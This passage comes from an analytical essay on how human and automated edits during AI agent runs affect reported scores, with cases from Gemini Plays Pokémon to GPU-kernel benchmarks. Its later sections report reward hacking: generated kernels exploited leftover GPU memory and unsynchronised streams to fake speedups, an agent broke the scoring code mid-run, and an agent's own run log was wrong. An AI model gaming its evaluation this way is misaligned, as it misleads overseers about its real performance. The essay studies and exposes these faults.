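The paper credits the restart fix to both a human and the system. The list of interventions includes it as a human correction, but the main text presents it as an example of the system correcting itself by tracing the fault to a damaged file and writing the rule that prevents it. In a fuller account in an appendix, the system also traces the fault, but the account then refers to "a one-time human diagnosis". A person may have spotted the cause and left the rest to the system. Zhou and colleagues' definition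 of a self-evolving agent requires the system to generate its own updates, so whether the new skill counts as the agent's improvement or the person's depends on who diagnosed the fault.

Fixes are better judged by whether the run would have produced the same result without them than by whether they will recur. The hardware rules probably changed how long calculations took but not their results. The safeguards against killing jobs mattered only if a job would otherwise have died. Without the restart fix, at least one calculation would never have finished. The 0.5 limit changed a headline number. Sorting the fixes this way takes more work than calling them all setup, but it shows readers which ones may have affected the results. Fei and colleagues could also test their forecast by rerunning the project from scratch with the four skills installed and no further technical help.

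### Making the edits before the run

Finishing all the edits before the reported runs begin can avoid the dispute. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built a system in which a coding agent chooses a research question, carries out the study on a laptop and writes a paper. He changed the agent's instructions over 13 development runs. After a further pilot run, he froze everything, recorded a digital fingerprint of every file and registered in advance a plan to report every run that started and not to drop or repeat any run after seeing its result.

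Fujimura reports five runs in which a second agent managed the session, so the person only supplied an access key and opened the terminal. After the start, the research agent received 19 messages across the five runs. Twelve were instructions to resume after it hit a usage limit, two were instructions to resume after another kind of stop, and five contained a review written by another language model. The resumption messages used wording fixed in advance. The logs contain no research advice or requests for permission.

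This strictness meant that mistakes stayed in. In three runs, after the software had automatically shortened the agent's conversation history, the agent mistook an old resumption message for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds before its deadline. In one of these runs, it noticed the mistake and withdrew the extra entry. Fujimura took all the times he reports from separate records kept by the managing agent. The extra seconds made no practical difference, since even the tightest run finished 17 minutes early, but they show that an agent's own log of its run can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it.

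Fujimura had planned to exclude the pilot and do five more runs. After seeing the results of three of those, he decided to count the pilot as the first of the five and skip the last one. He reports this as a deviation and says that the pilot's instructions, models and settings were identical to those of the later runs. The one difference was that the pilot's workspace contained no files from earlier runs. The later workspaces did, and only an instruction kept the agent from looking at them.

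Freezing the system moved the human contribution to an earlier date rather than removing it. The development runs show how large that contribution can be. In run 010, the instructions set the field as computer science, and none of the agent's 15 candidate questions was about a societal problem. For run 011, Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence inviting research on societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates were about them. He changed other instructions at the same time, so the added sentence may not explain the whole difference. If someone had made that edit halfway through a run without disclosing it, the agent would have seemed to turn to societal problems by itself.

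A freeze like this is harder to maintain with a self-modifying agent. Fujimura's runs took 7 to 18 hours to produce a first draft, and if one had failed, he would only have had to report it. A team that has spent $20,000 on the first 60 iterations of an 80-iteration run has a strong reason to fix the parser and continue.

### Repairing the pipeline and the instrument

Teams that can't let a run fail can still control how repairs enter the code. Biologists use optical pooled screens to see how switching off many different genes changes the appearance of cells, and analysing one screen means processing terabytes of images over several days. In *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis*, Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent operate an existing analysis program called Brieflow. Their system, Brieflow-auto, lets the agent adjust settings within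 fixed ranges and recover from known faults, for example by giving a job more memory. The agent may not change Brieflow's code or its quality thresholds during a run. When the agent finds a bug, it files a public report with a proposed fix, which Brieflow's maintainers review and release in a new version.

Brieflow-auto also keeps a decision journal that labels each important choice as automatic, the agent's judgment or the researcher's decision. These labels are close to the distinctions a reader needs, but the journals are available only on request. The agent also conducts a set-up interview, in which it asks the researcher for missing facts. Di Bernardo and colleagues re-analysed five older screens, but the interview record survives for only two. In those two, the researcher supplied 14 and 12 of the 212 settings.

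The effect of the ban on code changes depends on what counts as a run. When the team tried Brieflow-auto on a drug screen from another laboratory, the first stage failed because Brieflow couldn't read the microscope's files. The analysis resumed after the maintainers accepted a fix (change 246). It failed again one stage later (fixed in change 248), and then again because of how the microscope named its samples (fixed in change 249). Each fix came between two stretches of the same analysis, which makes it a mid-run patch. These patches are exceptionally well documented, since each has a number, a description of the first symptom and public code. The agent proposed the fixes, and the maintainers adapted some of them before accepting them.

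Six of the eleven fixes the team listed were for problems that raised no error message, so a record based on crashes and restarts would have missed them. In one case, a summary that should have described each sample separately was adding up whole columns of samples, and only a check of the output revealed the error.

The comparison with the older analyses also shows that a good record of human edits can't always separate their effects from the agent's. The agent's runs found between 3.8% and 39.2% more usable cells than people had found in the same five sets of images. The steps that read and assign the genetic barcodes used the same code both times, but the team had changed other parts of Brieflow to make it easier for an agent to run. Di Bernardo and colleagues acknowledge that separating the agent's contribution from those changes would take further experiments, and that more usable cells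 doesn't necessarily mean more accurate results.

Some repairs involve things other than software. In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) had an agent run an instrument that fires ions at a sample and weighs the fragments that come off. Each measurement destroys the spot it measures, so a mistake wastes material that can't be recovered. After checking each result, the agent could accept it, correct a setting and measure again elsewhere, repeat the measurement once unchanged, or stop and call a person.

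In a session of 35 measurements over 8.1 hours, the agent called a person once. The ion source had cut out during a measurement, and the agent discarded the result and tried again. The second attempt gave signals about 30% too low, so the agent concluded that the problem wasn't temporary and stopped. An operator realigned the source, the third attempt passed, and the remaining 28 measurements ran without help. Ievlev and colleagues put the total time a person spent at the instrument at 40 minutes, including launching the session and watching the first few measurements.

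Unlike most of the others, this short record of a small repair lets readers see that results from early and late in the session are comparable, without having to trust that the realignment changed nothing else. The two failed measurements were discarded and repeated, so no result from the faulty source entered the data. At the end of the session, the agent repeated a reference measurement from the morning. The quantity of interest had changed by 2.5%, although the raw signal had changed by 12%.

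### What each record contains

To judge how a human edit affected a result, a reader most needs to know when the edit happened, exactly what changed and why, the scores before and after, and whether anyone re-scored the earlier results.

| Record | Time | Exact change | Reason | Scores before and after | Earlier results re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and Saadeldin | Phase only | Short summaries | For some entries | For every experiment, but not tied to edits within a phase | Phase 2's best version only, on ImageNet-1K |
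| Fei and colleagues | Project stage, for the approvals | Short summaries; exact for the 0.5 limit | For some entries | Number of results before and after the 0.5 limit | Yes, after one change of calculation settings |
| Fujimura | Yes | Yes, fixed messages | Yes | No repairs during the runs | Not needed |
| Di Bernardo and colleagues, drug screen | Order of fixes and stage | Yes, public code | Yes | No | Not reported |
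| Ievlev and colleagues | Yes | Named, without settings | Yes | Yes | Failed measurements repeated, reference checked at the end |

The reasons for edits are the easiest to find, probably because people remember why they fixed something. The exact changes are recorded less consistently. Safdar and Saadeldin state in one appendix that their supplementary files include every revision of the instructions, but in another they list the same documents as final versions. If the files contain only the final versions, nobody outside the team can see what instructions the agent was reading earlier in the project.

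Re-scoring earlier experiments after a fix is rare, and one sequence in Safdar and Saadeldin's list shows why it matters. In Phase 1b, the agent tried a larger filter size in one part of the network and rejected it. Seven experiments later, an entry describes verifying that the filters were the original size, and accuracy rose by 0.25 points. The paper's summary of gains calls this a "fix". Most likely, the rejected setting had stayed in place by accident until the agent or a person noticed. If so, the six experiments in between ran on a faulty version, including one that the agent discarded because it made almost no difference. The list shows no sign that anyone retested them, and the project's total improvement includes the recovered 0.25 points.

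The missing dates also make it hard to judge the effect of an instruction in Phase 2, when people told the agent to put structural changes ahead of tuning. The instruction may have come after experiment 15, since experiments 11 to 15 all changed settings and the next twelve all changed code. If so, it doesn't seem to have helped much. The agent had kept eight of its 14 listed changes up to then but kept only two of the 17 that followed, and accuracy rose by just 0.19 points. However, easy gains might have been running out anyway, and the agent might have switched to code changes before anyone told it to. A date for the instruction would have let readers check whether it came before the switch.

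## Comparisons that measure what the edits were worth

A dated record shows when people changed an agent, but measuring how much a change helped requires running the agent with and without it, and few projects have paid for those runs. The best-known pair of runs is from Gemini Plays Pokémon, an agent that plays a video game rather than doing research. Its developer repaired it in public for five weeks, then restarted it from the beginning and did not intervene again.

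### One game, finished twice

On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began a live stream in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game from 1996. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and finishes by winning the Pokémon League. Gemini read the screen poorly, so Zhang's program took facts from the game's memory and passed them to the model as text. The program also kept a map that filled in as the agent explored. Every 25 turns a second copy of Gemini criticised the play. A third copy planned routes, and a fourth solved puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches.

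All of this is agent code, though the developer and Google both call it the harness. The game itself determines whether the player has won, so no edit to the agent code could have made the grading more lenient.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the times for both runs. Run 1, in which the developer changed the set-up as difficulties arose, took 813 hours. Run 2 took half as long, 406.5 hours. Google calls Run 2 fully autonomous and says it had a "final fixed scaffold".

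The halving doesn't measure what the edits were worth. Run 2 had all of them from its first hour, so it wasn't a run without edits. The missing comparison is a run that keeps the agent code of 28 March to the end, and neither Google nor the developer reports one. Several other things also changed between the two runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp 03-25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 |
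| Agent code | Changed along the way | Final version throughout |
| Told to play as a newcomer | No | Yes |
| Route to Cinnabar Island | By Pallet Town and Route 21 | Also through the Seafoam Islands |
| Attempts at the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |

Run 2 built on everything the developer had learned in Run 1, most clearly in the case of the boulder tool. In Run 1, the agent reached Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, and solved two of its four boulder puzzles unaided. The developer added the tool after the agent made slow progress on the other two, and the 813 hours include the time lost before then. In Run 2, the agent had the tool from the start and could use it on every boulder puzzle.

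The newer model may account for some of the gain. Google tried different Gemini models with the same agent code and found that the choice of model strongly affected progress. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that the developer co-wrote, reports that in another game, Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in roughly half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same agent code. The effect in Pokémon Blue was probably smaller, because Runs 1 and 2 used two previews of one model rather than models a generation apart.

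*Gemini 2.5* plots the number of actions for Run 2 but not for Run 1, so readers can't tell whether the agent took fewer steps in Run 2 or took them faster. If the later preview only responded faster, the run would take fewer hours without the agent playing any better.

The route would have slowed Run 2 down, because it went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor dungeon that Run 1 avoided and that Google considers probably the hardest in the game. The newcomer instruction, in which the developer told Gemini to disregard what it remembered about events and item locations, could have helped or hurt. Gemini had at several points spent many hours looking for a drink called Tea, which exists only in a remake of the game. The instruction seems to have prevented several such mistakes, but Google's researchers suspect that it also kept the model from using correct memories in a few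 critical places.

Luck is harder to allow for, because one obstacle can take up much of a run. In one game the agent lost to an early opponent and then trained two creatures for over 24 hours before the rematch. In another it was stuck for four hours on the Cycling Road, in a spot that a human player could have left at once. The road pushes the player south, and the program's delay between button presses was too long for the agent to walk back up the slope. It escaped by using a move that flies the player to another town. If the developer had shortened the delay after the first hour, the agent would have saved three hours, and a viewer who saw only the timings would have thought it had found a way out sooner.

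Google reports one run of each kind. Nobody has measured how much two runs with the same model and the same agent code would differ, so a reader can't tell how much of the 406.5-hour gap is due to chance.

### Two accounts of the second run

According to the developer's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), which survives in a copy from 12 June, he first started Run 2 on 17 May. He reset it on 22 May so that viewers could watch it alongside a rival stream, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 was starting the near-identical Pokémon Red. Google mentions only the 22 May date.

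He describes the new run as identical to the abandoned one "with minor harness improvements", then says in the next paragraph that there were "no changes to prompts or tooling". Both can be true if the improvements were to something like the connection to the game, but he doesn't list them. So the final version dates from 22 May rather than from the end of Run 1. That doesn't contradict Google's account, since neither account describes an edit between 22 May and the finish.

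The developer decided in advance that if Gemini became truly stuck because of a limitation in the system, he would make the necessary improvement and start over. This affects what the finish can prove, because every completed run is free of edits only because he would have discarded any run that needed one. The only reset he reports had nothing to do with performance. But the abandoned run had been going for up to five days, and neither account includes its milestone times, which would have provided a second sample of almost the same set-up with little extra work.

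The two accounts also differ on help during Run 1. The developer admits to one specific hint. He told Gemini that the player has to talk to a certain opponent twice to get an item called the Lift Key, because of a bug that a later edition of the game fixed. *Gemini 2.5* lists the search for the Lift Key among its examples of long-range planning and doesn't mention the hint. The example may still be valid, since the agent got past that point again in Run 2, but a reader would want to know whether its instructions still included the hint. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, a news report on Run 1, adds that the developer corrected glitches and restricted the agent's use of items for escaping from caves.

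Many viewers asked whether the developer's interventions were cheating. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he answers that they weren't, because the system was still in development and he stepped in to improve its general reasoning and decisions. He writes that he never gave it a walkthrough or directions for a particular area, except for the Lift Key. He adds that the Claude project had gone through similar refinements before its stream began.

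Critics answered that the agent code was a bigger problem than the hints. It changed during the run and gave Gemini maps and labels that Claude didn't have, so a fast finish partly measured one programmer's skill at building tools. For example, the developer added the boulder tool because the agent was slow in one particular cave, though by his definition the tool isn't a hint because it contains no puzzle solutions. He agrees with much of this criticism, asks people not to treat the stream as a benchmark, and says the two models can't be compared directly.

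His point about Claude is fair but doesn't settle the matter. The published hours exclude work done before a stream starts but include work done during it, along with the time the agent wasted before each repair. Fujimura's frozen research agent had the same advantage. The developer can claim, and roughly does, that Gemini finished Pokémon Blue with agent code that he improved during the run, and then finished it again without further edits.

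### An earlier clean rerun

OpenAI faced the same question six years earlier with OpenAI Five, a set of neural networks that learned to play Dota 2 by training rather than by following a prompt. Dota 2 is a team video game with long matches and much hidden information. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 and later won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

People edited OpenAI Five throughout its ten months of training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) reports about twenty "surgeries", roughly one every two weeks. In each surgery, the developers changed the network or its training environment but kept what the system had already learned. Starting again after each change would have been far slower.

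To test whether the final agent's skill depended on this particular sequence of edits, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch using only the final set-up. Rerun became stronger than the original, so the final set-up was enough without training on the earlier versions.

The Rerun comparison is better evidence than Run 2 of Gemini Plays Pokémon, because OpenAI didn't swap in a newer ready-made model between the two attempts. But it doesn't show how much any single surgery helped either. Rerun also began with everything people had learned in the first ten months, so its training time can't be compared with the original's without accounting for that human work.

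### Agent code helps some models and hurts others

Researchers can measure how much agent code contributes by holding the model fixed and varying the code, then repeating the test with other models. Karten and colleagues did this with Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald. They automated the job that the developer of Gemini Plays Pokémon had done by hand. At regular intervals, a "refiner" (the same language model with different instructions) checks the agent's recent play for failures such as walking in circles or calling a tool wrongly. It then rewrites the agent's instructions, helper agents, stored routines and notes, and the game continues without a restart.

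The control condition was a bare interface with the screen, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a general prompt. Each combination of model and agent code had at least three runs, and the Emerald runs lasted 24 hours each. The table gives the median share of 31 milestones that the agent reached in Emerald, with the median cost in model fees:

| Model | Bare interface | With the refiner |
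|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 13% or less, at a similar or higher cost |

The strongest model finished for 40% less money. For the middle model, Flash, the table shows a version of the refiner that started with agent code from an earlier successful run and kept revising it. That version gained three points and cost 40% more, and the other versions gave more variable results on Flash. The weakest model did worse with every version of the refiner than without it.

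The value of an edit depends on the model, so a reader can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount. Helper agents and stored notes that reduce the cost of running a strong model can mislead a weak one. The type of benefit also varies. Gemini 3.1 Pro could reach nearly every milestone without help, so the agent code mostly made it cheaper to run. If a project reported only how far its agent got, its results would barely show even a large cost reduction.

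The same model played the game and wrote the edits, so the results don't show why Flash-Lite got worse. It may have written bad agent code or been unable to use good agent code. Giving Flash-Lite the code that Pro wrote would help show which. A person who patches a weak agent is usually a better programmer than the agent, so human edits might help more than Flash-Lite's own. Consistent with this, agent code that people built by hand for these games was still more efficient than the refiner's, although the refiner closed most of the gap.

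Karten and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of edits made during a run. Two versions of the agent started with the same code from an earlier run, but the refiner kept changing only one of them. On a test of how directly the agent's stored routines could cross a map, the version that kept changing did at least as well as the frozen one throughout. A program made these edits, but a team could test human patches the same way by copying the agent and patching only one copy.

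Their paper also gives an example of how much time a small repair can save. In August 2025 Gemini was playing Pokémon Yellow Legacy with permission to write its own tools. It wrote one for choosing a destination from a menu and deleted an older tool to make room. To run the new tool, it had to put a certain word in one field of its reply, but it put something else there for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. A developer could have saved most of that time by changing a line or two of code so that the parser accepted the reply.

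### One added note

Sometimes the system itself writes the patch and records the result. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous research system from the bank Morgan Stanley. Given a dataset and a goal, the system writes its own evaluation harness and runs up to 50 experiments on a GPU cluster. When more than 40% of recent experiments have failed, a supervising language model reads the error logs, adds advice to a document that every agent sees, and stores the change in a version history.

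In one campaign, the agents wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. More than 45% of the first 15 experiments failed. The supervisor found that the evaluation harness passed inputs to the kernel by name, while the agents had assumed a fixed order. The supervisor added a note explaining how the harness calls the kernel, and within three experiments the error rate had dropped below 10%.

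This edit shows how large an effect a few words can have. It involved no human intervention, but a developer reading the same logs would probably have written the same note.

The size of the drop is less certain than the two percentages make it look. If the lower rate rests on only three new experiments, none of them failed, but even at the old failure rate three in a row would succeed about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). The supervisor also acts only after an unusually bad stretch, which tends to be followed by a better one even without a change. Hogan and colleagues didn't run a copy of the campaign without the note. The cause of the failures is better evidence that the note helped. A kernel that expects its inputs in the wrong form fails every time, so explaining the right form should remove those failures.

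Other interventions by the supervisor had much less effect. In a campaign on electricity data, more than half of the experiments failed because a new version of a software library had dropped some features. The supervisor documented three of the changes, and later experiments avoided those errors, but the overall failure rate stayed at 55% because of other faults. In a campaign on training language models, an agent repairing its own experiment broke the indentation of a file in the evaluation harness, so every later experiment crashed at launch. The supervisor repaired the file, but by then the campaign had used up its budget.

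In that last case, an agent whose job was to run experiments edited the scoring code in the middle of a run. The edit invalidated the campaign's last experiments, so the best score came from fewer valid attempts than the nominal 50.

Hogan and colleagues also repeated a whole campaign, which few projects do. They ran the experiment stage of the language-model task five times from identical inputs. The best results, in a measure of prediction error where lower is better, were 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020, with an average of 0.994.

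The system keeps a "playbook" of lessons from earlier experiments. Hogan and colleagues compare the score of one run without it, 0.9941, with the full system's 0.9697 and conclude that removing the playbook made the result 2.5% worse. But 0.9697 was one of the two best scores from the full system's five runs, and the score without the playbook matches the average of all five. The playbook may still help, but one run without it can't show that. Skipping the early stage in which the system studies the data gave a score of 1.091, much worse than any of the five, so that stage probably does matter.

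A project that makes one mid-run patch and sees a 2.5% gain has learned very little about the patch's effect if two identical runs can differ by more than 5%.

### Five sessions with each change and five without

*How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) has the cleanest test of single edits. It studied a tool that asks Claude Code to review a finished session and propose changes to its own instructions and settings. Treude and Baltes ran the tool after 30 sessions on SWE-bench Verified and got 125 proposals, of which the agent implemented 24. Eleven of these produced something they could test on another bug in the same project, and they added one change they had written themselves.

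For each of the 12 changes, the researchers picked a later bug where the targeted problem could arise. They tested one change on two bugs, which made 13 comparisons. In each comparison, the agent attempted the bug in five sessions with the old set-up and five with the change, always with the same task prompt and a fresh copy of the environment. The researchers then checked whether the agent still did what the change was meant to prevent. One change, for example, told the agent which command runs the tests in SymPy, a mathematics library, so that it wouldn't first try a program that wasn't installed.

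Six of the 13 comparisons revealed nothing about whether the change worked. In five, the original problem came up in at most one of the five unmodified sessions. In the sixth, the agent never used the change. The other seven gave these results:

| Project and change | Sessions with the unwanted action, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy, names the right test command | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy, lists three tests known to fail | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
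| Astropy, repairs stale data and checks failures against a list | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sphinx, first list of known failures | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sphinx, second list of known failures | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SymPy, list of known failures in two packages | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| pytest, lists three tests known to fail | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The lists were supposed to save the agent from checking whether a failed test had been failing before it touched the code. They worked only when they included the tests the agent ran into. A list from one session often missed the failures in the next, so the agent checked anyway.

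With five sessions on each side, chance could explain some of the differences. If the SymPy command had no effect and five of the ten sessions made the mistake at random, all five would fall in the unmodified group once in 252 times. For the first Astropy change, which went from three sessions to none, the equivalent figure is one in 12. The SymPy result is therefore fairly secure, but the first Astropy result is only suggestive. The drop in checks after the other Astropy change is harder to explain, because the stale data it was designed to repair never caused a failure in those sessions. Either something else in the change reduced the checks, or the drop was luck.

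Treude and Baltes also tested three of the changes on unrelated bugs to see whether they did any harm. One of the Sphinx lists included an instruction to treat any unlisted failure as the agent's own fault. On an unrelated bug, the agent made the extra check that the list was meant to prevent in four of five sessions, but in none of the unmodified sessions. The median session time rose from 82 seconds to 245. The successful SymPy change, which came with a second instruction to run some style checks, also raised the median time, from 88 seconds to 156.

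None of these 12 edits had a clear effect on the score. In every comparison, the number of sessions that fixed the bug differed by at most one. An edit can therefore change an agent's behaviour in every session without visibly changing the benchmark result. A reader who looks for unreported edits only where scores jump would miss all of them.

The study is a limited guide to human patches. Claude Code wrote 11 of the changes, although people selected them. Because the bugs were chosen so that each problem could occur, useful changes would probably help less often on ordinary bugs. Each change also stayed fixed during its test, so the study doesn't cover edits that affect which version of an agent survives.

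### What each design can establish

These comparisons answer different questions, but they can be ranked by how much they reveal about the value of an edit. The strongest design comes first:

| Design | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sessions with and without one change | Treude and Baltes | The effect of that change on the tested tasks | Effects on other tasks and on later versions |
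| Repeated runs with and without a set of changes, on several models | Karten and colleagues | The joint effect of the changes, and whether it depends on the model | Which change mattered |
| Failures before and after one change in a single run | Hogan and colleagues | That a known fault has gone, if the logs show its cause | The size of the effect |
| New run from scratch with the final version | OpenAI Five | That the final version works without edits along the way | What any edit was worth |
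| New run with the final version and a different model | Gemini Plays Pokémon | That the new combination can finish unaided | How much the edits, the model and luck each contributed |

The order of the third and fourth places is debatable. For a team that wants to know whether its finished agent is any good, a run from scratch is much more useful than a before-and-after count, because no later repair can contribute to the result. It ranks lower here only because it provides so little information about the edits. A before-and-after count deserves its higher place only when someone has traced the failures to a cause, as AlphaLab's supervisor did, because otherwise it just compares two stretches of a noisy run.

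None of these studies applied the first design to an agent that rewrites its own code over many generations. To do so, a team would copy the whole archive when the patch is made and continue some copies with the patch and some without. The Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000 for 80 iterations, or around $275 per iteration. At that rate, testing one patch with five copies on each side, each continued for ten iterations, would cost about $27,500, more than the original run.

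## Scoring errors that outside readers found after publication

Few readers could spend $27,500 to find out what one patch did to an agent. But an agent that writes code for graphics processors (GPUs) is scored on how fast the code runs, and anyone with a suitable card can time it again. In 2025 readers did this with two well-publicised systems and found serious faults in the evaluation harnesses. The developers fixed the harnesses after publishing their results rather than during a run, but the fixes still show how much a score can depend on the harness.

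### How KernelBench scores a kernel

A GPU kernel, like the ones AlphaLab's agents wrote, does one piece of work, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia's cards in CUDA, the company's programming platform. KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 tasks. In each task, the agent gets working code in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, and has to write a faster version that gives the same answers. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks.

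The harness runs the original code and the agent's version on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs agree to within a small tolerance. It then times both:

speedup = time of the original code / time of the agent's version

A speedup of 2 means the new code takes half as long. Speedups have no upper limit, so a few extreme results can dominate an average. One kernel with a speedup of 449 adds 1.8 to the average over 250 tasks.

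### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, which helped create The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. It uses several language models to translate a PyTorch task into a CUDA kernel and then try to speed it up. In each round, the system shows the models up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for better ones. It also keeps an archive of successful kernels to use as examples for other tasks. The system could therefore use a kernel with a false speedup as an example when generating later ones.

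Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations, according to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. But Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported a median speedup of only 1.34 times over all 250 tasks, and 1.52 times over the 186 tasks where the new kernel was at least as fast as the original. They also released more than 17,000 kernels, which they called verified, so other people could easily test them.

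Users on X soon disputed Sakana's claim that its AI could dramatically speed up model training. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to a news report reposted by Kowatek, *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the original code had a subtle error.

By 24 February Sakana AI had published an apology, saying that some kernels had escaped the correctness check through a "memory exploit" in the harness and that the system could also exploit some of the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI didn't explain the memory exploit in the apology, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes a pattern that fits. The harness runs the original code, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. It then runs a kernel that does nothing, and the kernel's output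 happens to occupy the same memory. The harness reads the leftover answer and marks it correct. Running the agent's kernel first exposes the fault, because there is no leftover answer to read.

Accounts differ slightly on who found the exploit. In its statement, as copied on the Scrapbox notes page *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanks readers "like @main_horse" for testing the kernels and identifying that the system had cheated. The newsletter Import AI (2025) attributes the sentence about the memory exploit to a Twitter user, although the company wrote it. An outsider clearly exposed the problem, but it is less clear whether the outsider or the company traced it to memory.

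Sakana AI said it had made its harness more robust to eliminate "many of such loopholes" and was revising its paper. The statement gives no corrected speedups. A revision built around a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, followed in September 2025.

Some very large speedups on KernelBench are plausible without any cheating. Sakana AI's example of a 57-fold gain was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its main diagonal. The benchmark's original code builds and multiplies by the whole matrix, zeros included. Multiplying each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal entry gives the same answer with a tiny fraction of the arithmetic. CUDA-L1, a paper on another system, reports a 64-fold gain on this task from one line of ordinary PyTorch. A reader therefore can't dismiss a speedup just because it is large, though the CUDA-L1 result doesn't verify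 Sakana AI's kernel.

### CUDA-L1 and the extra streams

In *CUDA-L1* (July 2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained a language model to write faster code, using the measured speedup as its reward. The first version of the paper reports an average speedup of 17.7 times on Nvidia's A100 data-centre card, with a peak of 449 times. The peak on the newer H100 was 1,001 times.

Much of this speed came from the way KernelBench measured time. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams and can process several at once. KernelBench's clock started and stopped on the main stream. The trained model learned to put work on extra streams, so the clock could stop while the GPU was still calculating. The fix made the clock wait for every stream.

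On DeepReinforce's web page *CUDA-L1* (2025), the developers say that 82 of the 250 generated programs used this loophole and that it led to an overall 18-fold speedup. They call the 18-fold speedups "entirely fake", which is too harsh if they mean the overall average, since the page still reports an average speedup of 3.12 after the repair. If the other 168 programs averaged about 3, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50 to bring the overall figure to 17.7.

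The team had taken unusual care over measurement. They tested each program on 1,000 random inputs, where earlier work had used five. During training they timed each candidate for 30 minutes on an otherwise idle GPU and varied whether the original or the new code ran first. They remeasured any speedup above 3 on a second card of the same type and accepted it only if the two results agreed within 10%. These precautions protect against random variation but not against a timer that stops too early, because the second card would give the same wrong result.

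On the Hugging Face discussion page for *CUDA-L1*, a reader wrote that he and others had independently tested the code and found severe benchmarking errors in every problem they looked at. He listed unsynchronised streams, stored results that passed the correctness test during warm-up, and weak baselines. He tested five random problems himself, and after he fixed the timing and removed speed settings that PyTorch already offers, all five speedups were below 1.5×. The sample was small, but the developers didn't dispute his findings and replied that they had fixed the timing and added comparisons with stronger baselines.

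Apart from the timing fault, the reader objected that CUDA-L1's code used CUDA graphs while the original PyTorch code did not. This PyTorch feature records a sequence of operations and replays it with less overhead, and the reader argued that both programs should have it or neither should. CUDA-L1 used it to speed up one Level 3 network by a factor of 3.4, and DeepReinforce found that none of CUDA-L1's other changes to that network helped without it. When DeepReinforce added CUDA graphs to the original code as well, the median speedup over the whole benchmark fell from 1.42 to 1.20, and CUDA-L1's code was faster on only 147 of the 229 tasks compared. The original comparison is still useful to someone who runs PyTorch with its default settings and wants an agent to choose better ones, but it is less informative about whether the agent can write good kernels.

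### Comparing two versions of the paper

Preprint servers keep every version of a paper, so a reader can see what changed after a correction. For CUDA-L1, the average on the A100 fell by more than 80%, while most of the other measures changed less:

| Result on the A100 | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Average speedup | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Highest speedup | 449 | 120 |
| A quarter of tasks at or above | 7.08 | 2.25 |
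| Median speedup | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| A quarter of tasks at or below | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Correct programs, out of 250 | 249 | 249 |
| Programs faster than the original | 242 | 240 |

The fault is barely noticeable in the number of programs that beat the original. Some of these wins are tiny, and the number drops from 240 to 226 by DeepReinforce's standard, which counts only speedups above 1.01.

The versions also differ in which of the model's learned tricks they list. The first paper describes two that the team identified "during our initial training procedure". The model shrank the problem to reduce the calculation, and it stored old results to return later. DeepReinforce's page uses the same phrase but lists three tricks, with the stream loophole first. Read alone, the page suggests that the team knew about the loophole during training. But the first paper omits it and reports an average of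 17.7, which suggests that the team recognised it later and added it to the list without changing the phrase that introduces it. The page is dated 21 July 2025 but contains the corrected average, so its date probably doesn't show when the team made the change.

The drop from 17.7 to 3.12 may not be due to the timing repair alone. DeepReinforce also describes new defences for use during training, including a second language model that checks suspicious code and a database of more than 500 known tricks. If the team retrained the model with these defences, the later version tested different programs with a different clock, so both a and h in the earlier formula changed. Re-timing the original 250 programs with the repaired clock would isolate the clock's effect.

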